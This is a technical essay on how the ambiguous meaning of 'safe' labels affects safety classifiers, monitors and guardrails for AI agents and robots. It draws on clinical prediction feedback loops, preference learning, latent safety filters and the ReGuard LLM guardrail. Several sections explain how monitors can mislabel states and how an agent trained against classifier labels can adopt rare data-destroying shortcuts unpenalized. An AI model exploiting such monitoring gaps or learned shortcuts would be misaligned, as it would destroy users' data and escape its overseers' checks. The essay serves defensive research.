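The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers nevertheless considered the networks too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they had no way to find others like it. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

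Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on data from 14,199 of the patients. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but a person could see that pattern in the model and remove it.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured the effect in pneumonia data from 1989. A history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18%, and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. They distinguish a patient's "underlying risk" from the "effective risk" that remains after treatment.

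Such patterns have persisted as medicine has improved. Lengerich and colleagues also analysed intensive-care records from one hospital spanning three decades. In all three versions of the data, the risk of death falls again once blood sodium is extremely high, probably because doctors treat severe cases more aggressively than mild ones. A similar effect for creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, has become stronger over the years. Testing a model on more patients from the same hospital won't expose the problem, because those patients received the same kind of care.

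Even a simple question about a patient's risk can have several correct answers. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, used data on 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, some of whom later received a new kidney. They imagined a 50-year-old who is starting dialysis and asks about the next ten years:

| Question | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Would I die if nobody received transplants? | 59–62% |
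| Will I die if transplants remain as available as in recent years? | 43% |
| Will I die before I get a transplant? | 34% |
| Will I be alive and still without a transplant? | 5% |

The 43% figure is a current-policy prediction, where the policy is how the health system allocates kidneys. The 59–62% figure assumes a policy that nobody follows. To estimate it, the researchers have to assume that they measured everything that affected both a patient's chance of a transplant and their survival, and the data can't confirm this. The other three answers don't need this assumption, but they hold only as long as transplant practice stays about the same. Van Geloven and colleagues also cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. Five of the publications don't mention how they dealt with transplants, so nobody can tell which kind of risk they predict. Similarly, nobody can tell what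 a "safe" label means if its intended reading isn't stated.

*From algorithms to action* (2024) points out that models of this kind assume doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) object to the claim that any prediction model that ignores causes may be futile or even harmful, because such models are meant to predict an outcome, not to establish what an intervention would change. This is a fair defence, and it also applies to current-policy labels. Those labels suit the decision whether to interrupt the present agent, but they become misleading when an engineer uses them to decide whether to replace the agent or remove a safeguard.

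### When the verdict changes the outcome

A harmful model can look good because people act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these patients would benefit most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

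Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and that, when everyone received treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. If survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20% without treatment, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference between the groups has grown.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to base treatment on it, then either they haven't changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to survival. The proof covers simple cases in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Even so, it shows that stable accuracy isn't always a good sign for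 a model whose purpose is to change what people do.

A useful model can also seem to get worse when people act on its alarms. If engineers respond to every alarm in C by rolling back the migration, no data are lost there, and 10 of the 15 alarms look false. These are the same 10 that are wrong on the some-policy reading, since the engineers have shown that a safe way out existed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect for medical alarms. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its observed sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) was about 40% too low, and the share of its alarms that seemed correct was about 65% too low, although the model hadn't changed.

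Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine supplies the blood with oxygen, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for one group of transplant patients. They don't get the treatment, more of them die, and after retraining on the new data the model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved since, but the data can't show that because nobody in this group receives it.

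### Training an agent against the classifier

A similar loop can develop when a classifier's labels become part of an agent's reward. The server example shows this if we add a move from B to C, in which the agent starts a migration. The original agent would continue a faulty migration, so the classifier labels C unsafe. If entering a state labeled unsafe reduces the agent's reward, a new version of the agent learns never to start a migration.

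That prevents some losses, but the agent also gets no practice in C, so it never learns the safe policy there, which is to roll back. If an engineer's abandoned migration later puts the agent in C, it will still continue the migration and destroy the data. New raters who apply the current-policy reading will again correctly call C unsafe.

B poses the opposite danger. It is labelled safe because the original agent was careful there. The agent isn't penalized for entering B, so a reward for finished work will draw it there more often. The classifier also rates B safe whether the agent edits carefully or takes risks, so the rating does nothing to preserve the care that the label assumed. A penalty for reaching D does discourage deletion, provided that the loss occurs and is noticed during training. If a shortcut destroys data only once in 100,000 uses, or if nobody notices the loss for a month,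 the agent may adopt the shortcut without ever being penalized. It would then resemble the updated agent with more write access, for which the classifier was only 35% accurate.

Retraining on new labels is more likely to correct the error in B than the one in C. More agents enter a state that is wrongly classified as safe, so the harm eventually shows up in the data. If the state is wrongly classified as unsafe, agents avoid it and nobody collects the evidence that could correct the mistake. This follows from the example and agrees with the medical cases, but there seem to be no measurements of such feedback loops in software agents whose raters and developers had different readings in mind.

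### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) measures the effects of a related confusion in learning from human preferences. Most programs that learn from preferences still assume that people compare total rewards, even though regret predicted people's choices between clips better than total reward did in the delivery-van experiment.

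In that case, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. The program then treats this function as a reward and trains an agent to collect as much of it as possible.

The confusion would be harmless with the exact function, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent can therefore never collect more than 0 in total, and it reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time.

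A learned function has errors, however, and a constant error is especially hard to avoid because the preferences can't reveal it. Both clips in a comparison have the same length, so adding a constant to the value of every step changes both totals equally and doesn't affect which clip the model predicts people will prefer. Suppose each step of a task has a reward of −1, so that waiting has an advantage of −1. If all the learned values are too high by 0.5, waiting still has a value of −0.5 per step, and the agent finishes the task. But an error of 1.5 raises the value of waiting to 0.5 per step, and the agent then does best by waiting forever.

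Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. One agent treated the learned function as a reward, and another took the action with the highest learned value in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the better agent was the one Knox and colleagues would have predicted from whether an agent could earn a positive total by going in circles. The learned values came closer to the harmless case when the data also included clips that continued after the end of a task, with no further reward. Knox and colleagues call the mistake "not ruinous" on average, but warn that it often gives agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

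They also suggest why the mistake does so little damage in chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply were a separate decision, so rewards don't add up over a conversation. Picking the reply with the highest advantage is then correct, whatever the developers call the function.

A classifier trained on current-policy labels can work well as an alarm for the present agent but badly as a rule for giving a new one access, just as the learned function works for choosing an action but not always for adding up rewards. The mild results of Knox and colleagues may not carry over to safety labels, though. Exact advantage and true reward lead to the same best policies, which limits the damage. The readings of "safe" lack this protection, since the current-policy and every-policy verdicts on B are opposites.

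### Spotting danger and choosing actions

A classifier can be good at recognizing dangerous states and still be little help in choosing what to do in them. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) showed this with simulated robot arms. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed 16 sequences of ten actions. A simulator played out each sequence to check whether it would break a safety rule, for example by knocking an object out of place or tilting something the robot was carrying.

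Bolla used these labels from 46,202 decisions to train six critics. Five received the proposed actions as input, and the sixth received only the state. Bolla then tested the critics in new layouts, measuring how well they separated safe from unsafe proposals across all decisions and how well they ranked the 16 proposals within a single decision.

| Critics | AUC across all decisions | AUC within one decision |
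|---|---|---|
| Five critics that received the actions | 0.778–0.864 | 0.551–0.560 |
| One critic that received only the state | 0.864 | 0.5, because it can't tell the proposals apart |

Across all decisions, the critic without any information about the actions did as well as the best of the others, so the critics' scores mainly reflected how dangerous the state was. When the robot's first proposal was unsafe but at least one other was safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Better choices were possible, since the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points when the simulator compared the proposals and could fall back on lifting the arm if all of them were unsafe.

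A mismatch between readings can't explain the poor ranking. Each label covers ten actions fixed in advance, so labeling required no assumption about what the robot would do later. Bolla's data suggest a shortage of useful examples instead. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) had both safe and unsafe proposals. In a later check, ranking improved slightly as the critics received more of these decisions.

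These decisions are also where a mismatch would matter. If only the 16 proposals count as available policies, and only the next ten actions matter, these decisions are exactly the states on which the every-policy and some-policy readings disagree. Switching the labels from one reading to the other would reverse the label in every state where the robot's choice affects safety, but those states make up only 3.6% of the training decisions, so a developer who checked overall accuracy would hardly notice.

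Bolla did not test human raters or a change of reading, and all the critics' training data came from one robot policy. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm a mismatch does in practice. But a high overall score, like high agreement between raters, is weak evidence that there is no mismatch.

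## Ways to fix or recover the reading behind a label

Accuracy and agreement figures can hide a mismatch, so developers need another way to know what their labels mean. They can tell raters which policies to consider, or ask only about harm that has already happened and let a computer work out what could follow. They can also let raters look ahead as they please and then try to estimate what the raters expected.

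### Naming the policy in the question

People can learn to judge an agent by a rule someone else chose, at least in a simple task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments with Knox and colleagues' delivery van task. All participants learned the same rewards, and the researchers tried to change only how people used them when comparing two clips. One group was meant to compare the clips by summed reward and another by regret, while a control group got no rule.

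In the first experiment, a display beside each clip showed its summed reward or its regret. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved significantly towards the intended rule in both groups. This would rarely help in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the choices are meant to reveal.

The second experiment instead trained people to calculate the relevant quantity. They practised with feedback on pairs of clips, including pairs on which the two rules disagree, and were told which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a path because the van might score more later. Training worked for both rules, but the final question also named the rule (one version was "which path has the highest score so far?"), so training may not explain the whole effect.

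The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Effect when the target was summed reward | Effect when the target was regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number beside each clip | 39–43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
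| Train people, then test them on the same task | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train people, then test them on a new task | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | Slight shift, not significant |

The new task in the third row involved a spaceship and different rewards. People who had learned to use regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned summed reward. They rated their ability to calculate regret at 4.6 out of 7, while the summed-reward group rated their ability to calculate summed reward at 6.0. The researchers suspect fatigue. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

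A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the van task with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. The question produced no significant shift towards that rule, but it did produce a significant shift towards regret. In the main wording experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people for failing comprehension or attention checks, so the results describe people who understood the task unusually well.

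A developer could write a separate safety question for each reading:

| Reading | Possible question | Answer that means "safe" | B (write access) | C (half-finished migration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-policy | If this agent keeps working as it did in the recording, will it destroy data? | No | Safe | Unsafe |
| Some-policy | Is there a way to continue from here without losing data? | Yes | Safe | Safe |
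| Every-policy | Could any commands available to this agent destroy data? | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |

These wordings are untested, and the van experiments suggest that wording alone may not be enough. Raters should probably also practise on states like B and C, where the readings lead to different labels, and get feedback. For the current-policy reading, the instructions could tell raters not to call a state unsafe merely because the agent could delete something. Researchers could then use the experiment outlined earlier, with careful, harmful and lucky recordings, to check whether the training worked.

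Raters can consider every policy without listing them all, which nobody could do even for a small server. Every-policy labels match predictions about the most destructive agent possible, so raters could be asked whether an attacker in control of the agent could destroy the data. Answering no is harder than answering yes, because one route to harm is enough for a yes, while a no requires being sure that no route exists, not even through an undiscovered flaw in the database software.

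Limited imagination makes every-policy labels too lenient, because a rater who overlooks a route to harm will call an unsafe state safe. It makes some-policy labels too strict, because a rater who overlooks a way out, such as the rollback in C, will call a safe state unsafe.

The main objection to this approach is that someone who has never seen the agent at work can understand the current-policy question perfectly and still have to guess. Asking all three questions would at least make the labels useful to more people, and raters wouldn't have to answer all three every time. Because "safe" on a stricter reading implies "safe" on the weaker ones, a rater can start with the strictest question and stop at the first "safe". For the hypothetical 100 sessions considered earlier (60 in A, 25 in B, 10 in C and 5 in E), this takes 155 answers instead of 300.

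### Labelling visible harm and computing the rest

Raters don't need to assume a policy if they only have to recognize harm that has already happened. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such labels to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Nobody can easily write down a formula for a spill or for the way sweets move inside a soft bag, but anyone can see sweets on a table. The method, which they call a latent safety filter, has four steps:

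1. Record the robot at work. The data consisted of 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 used random movements, 150 lifted the bag without a spill and 150 spilled the sweets.
2. Train a world model, a neural network that compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state z′ after any action.
3. Label the images that show a spill, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for spills.
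4. Use reachability analysis inside the world model to find the states from which the robot can still avoid a spill.

The last step looks for a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}.

This is the earlier formula for V* with the signs reversed, so a positive value now means "safe". The latent state has too many dimensions to compute V exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning on imagined runs. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and, if V would fall below a small threshold, substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

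The filter takes a maximum over actions, so it applies the some-policy reading. In principle, a developer could compute the other readings from the same labels. Replacing the maximum with the current policy's action gives the current-policy reading, and using a minimum gives the every-policy reading. After a software update, the developer would recompute V with the new policy, without needing new labels.

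Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct answer. The filter, which received only images and the car's heading, misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They also ran its safety policy from 250 states where a crash was avoidable, and it avoided a crash in 240 cases.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected harm only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The computed V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues developed reduced failures to 28%. With a stricter risk threshold, it reduced them to 22%, but the robot left the task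 unfinished in 70% of runs.

Under a deliberately poor policy, the real arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The same filter also worked with a human operator and didn't interfere with a good policy.

### What the world model doesn't know

The forecast now depends on the world model instead of the rater, and the world model can be wrong too. The filter still worked when the bag was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. In another test, the world model learned only from cars that drove straight or turned left. The filter then labelled states unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. The some-policy reading covers all available policies, but here the training data determined which policies counted as available.

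Gaps in the training data can also make a filter overestimate safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car heading for a forbidden zone that is absent from the training data. The world model therefore predicts that the car will suddenly reappear somewhere safe, and a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive into the zone.

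Their version trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. This disagreement, u, is a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The filter replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. Any transition with u above ε then counts as harm. Conformal prediction, which Feldman and colleagues used to set their alarm, sets ε so that few familiar transitions exceed it.

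Seo and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs in which a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original filter and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. The new filter covers only policies that stay in familiar situations, so it may classify a state as unsafe when the only way out is through unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model can be wrong in familiar situations, and that they can't guarantee zero failures.

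Another limitation is that the classifier fixes what counts as harm before anyone uses the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify harm later, with a picture of the outcome to avoid. A robot that sweeps clutter off a table can then avoid different areas at different times.

### A guardrail that learns how to recover

The same method can work for language-model agents if a simulator can show the consequences of their actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a monitor and a recovery policy together. Their system, ReGuard, is a one-billion-parameter Llama model that reads a text description of the situation. It learns from outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than human labels. It defines a safe state using the some-policy reading.

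In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove by itself. A comparison system with direct access to the simulator's state did so in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 39.5%. In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the Llama model that ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five.

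Pandya and colleagues then used one trained copy of ReGuard to supervise three language models of increasing size in the driving task. Without retraining, it raised the success rate of all three and beat the other guardrails each time. ReGuard could be reused this way because the some-policy reading doesn't depend on how the supervised model behaves.

One of the other guardrails was trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It stopped the simulation before most crashes, but a real car can't be removed from the road that way. A recovery policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone, but pairing the guardrail with it hardly helped, because the warnings came too late for any recovery.

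ReGuard's monitor has a different weakness. It correctly approved nearly all the actions after which its own recovery policy would keep the car safe, but it recognized only 56% of those after which the policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the policy's ability to recover. Their definition of safety requires only that some policy can avoid harm, while a user depends on the one policy that ReGuard has learned.

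Recovery is also harder when someone else has to carry it out. In another test, ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre in its prompt but could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

This approach is hard to use on a company's server mainly because it needs a simulator or a good world model. A developer could let agents destroy copies of a database in a closed test environment and label the results, which would handle D. But it would be much harder to reproduce everything else that affects a live server, such as other users, backups and connected services.

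### When raters look ahead anyway

Even if the instructions ask only about visible harm, a rater may mark an image as unsafe because the bag is about to tip. The computer then treats the expected spill as one that has already happened, and makes its own prediction on top of the rater's. Whether this makes the result even more cautious depends on how the rater predicted what would happen next.

Let S be the set of states that raters call safe. The computer treats all other states as harm states, and keeps a state only if some policy can stay in S forever from there. If S exactly follows one of the three readings, the computer returns S unchanged:

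1. The computer never adds a state, because every state outside S already counts as harm.
2. Suppose S is the current-policy safe set. The current policy never leads from a state in S to harm, so every state it reaches is also in S. It therefore stays in S forever, and the computer keeps every state.
3. In a finite model, the other two safe sets are the current-policy safe sets of the most careful and the most destructive agent, so step 2 applies to them too.

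If raters apply the current-policy reading to the server, they call only A and B safe. The correct some-policy answer also includes C, but the computation can't restore it, so the raters' error persists without growing. Errors in the other direction are removed. If raters call C safe because a rollback is possible, but the developer computes the current-policy reading, the computation removes C because the agent will continue the migration.

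A rule of thumb can be much worse. Suppose raters call a car unsafe whenever it is within 30 m of an obstacle, whatever its speed. At 20 m/s, the car from the earlier example needs 25 m for a hard stop. To stay out of the 30 m zone, it must start braking 30 + 25 = 55 m from the obstacle.

| What raters call unsafe | Limit in the labels at 20 m/s | Limit after the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a crash | 0 m | 25 m |
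| A crash that hard braking can't prevent | 25 m | 25 m |
| A crash that will happen if the car keeps braking gently | 50 m | 50 m |
| Any distance below 30 m | 30 m | 55 m |

The raters' limit was only 5 m too cautious at this speed, but the final limit is 30 m too cautious. The proof doesn't apply because a car at 31 m and 20 m/s counts as safe under the rule, although no policy can keep that car more than 30 m from the obstacle. Repeating the computation wouldn't add another 25 m, since a car that starts braking at 55 m can stay inside the new safe set.

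Labels that tolerate some risk can compound in the same way. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of leading to a second state, which has a 50% chance of ending in harm. The total risk is 1%, so a rater who accepts risks up to 1% calls the first state safe and the second unsafe. If the computer then treats the second state as harm, it calculates a 2% risk for the first state and labels that unsafe too.

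Learning from careful demonstrations instead of labels has the same problem. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that watch an expert and infer which states the expert is avoiding. It proves that, under ideal conditions, such a program finds the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. The reason is much the same as in the proof above. An expert who never crashes also never enters a state from which a crash is inevitable, so the expert behaves the same way whether the aim is to avoid only crashes or to avoid those states as well.

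Qadri and colleagues warn that the inferred set depends on the system the expert controlled, so it may not suit another system. Suppose a program inferred the 25 m limit from a car that can brake at 8 m/s². A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² would crash if it relied on that limit, but repeating the computation for its brakes gives the correct 50 m. A car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs only 20 m, yet the computation still returns 25 m because it treats crossing the old limit as harm.

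### Estimating what raters expected

If raters will look ahead anyway, a program can try to learn their expectations along with their goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* calls the score described earlier the "bootstrapped return". It adds the rewards in a clip to the value a person attaches to the clip's last state.

In its opening example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure as quickly as possible, and every step costs 1. Clip A costs 1 and ends at the left edge of a grid. Clip B costs 2 and ends elsewhere. A person who thinks that the left edge is a dead end prefers B. Someone who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, prefers A. With invented values for the last states, the scores could be:

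| Belief about the left edge | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| Leads to the right side | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

If the left edge is a dead end, a program that assumes everyone knows this could conclude from the second person's choice that they want the robot at the left edge. With bootstrapped return, the program can attribute the choice to a mistaken belief and still learn that the goal is the treasure.

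The program can separate goals from beliefs because rewards count at every step, while the believed value counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, the believed values cancel out and the choice depends only on the rewards. The program can then learn the believed values from clips with different endings. In a test on a 5×5 grid, two simulated people had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. Even when no pair contained clips with the same ending, about 15,000 comparisons brought the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with the same ending made learning faster.

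A theorem gives conditions under which this works in general. It has two assumptions:

- A reward function can express the person's preferences between complete, infinitely long futures.
- The person imagines that every clip continues under one particular policy and one set of rules for the environment, and prefers the clip with the better imagined future. In that imagined world, the starting state has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

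If both hold, some pair of a reward function and a value function explains all the person's choices between clips. The reward function in any such pair correctly expresses what the person wants, whichever policy they had in mind. This assumes enough data to identify the person's preference between every two clips.

Applying this to safety labels is an inference, since the theorem concerns preferences and the simulation involved no real people. In the server example, the rewards would describe how bad data loss is, and the value of C would show what raters expect to happen there. If they rate C nearly as highly as A, they probably expect a rollback or assume that somebody will choose one. A rating nearly as low as D's could mean that they expect the agent to continue or that they think a rollback would fail, so the value alone doesn't show which policy they have in mind.

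Ordinary safety labels don't contain enough information for this method. A label on a single state resembles a score for a clip with no steps. It reflects only the value the rater believes the state has, so a developer can't separate the rater's goals from their expectations. The developer would have to collect comparisons between clips, including pairs that end in the same state.

Permanent harm is a more serious problem because it violates the second assumption, which requires the effects of the starting state to fade. A server that starts in A or D stays in that state. If every day without the data costs the company money, the total loss is infinite. One possible remedy is to assume that raters imagine every session ending in the same final state, and to count the whole loss at the moment of deletion. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* allows such fictitious states, but raters may not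 imagine the future that way.

The method also assumes that watching a clip doesn't change the policy a rater imagines. In the dog experiment, people rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. A rater who sees an agent delete a table and restore it from a backup may expect worse from that agent than from one that only made edits, even if both clips end in the same state. The believed values then no longer cancel out, and the program may count the rater's distrust of the agent as dislike of the deletion. Avoiding this would require adding the agent's record as an input to the value function and giving the program comparisons between agents with different records.
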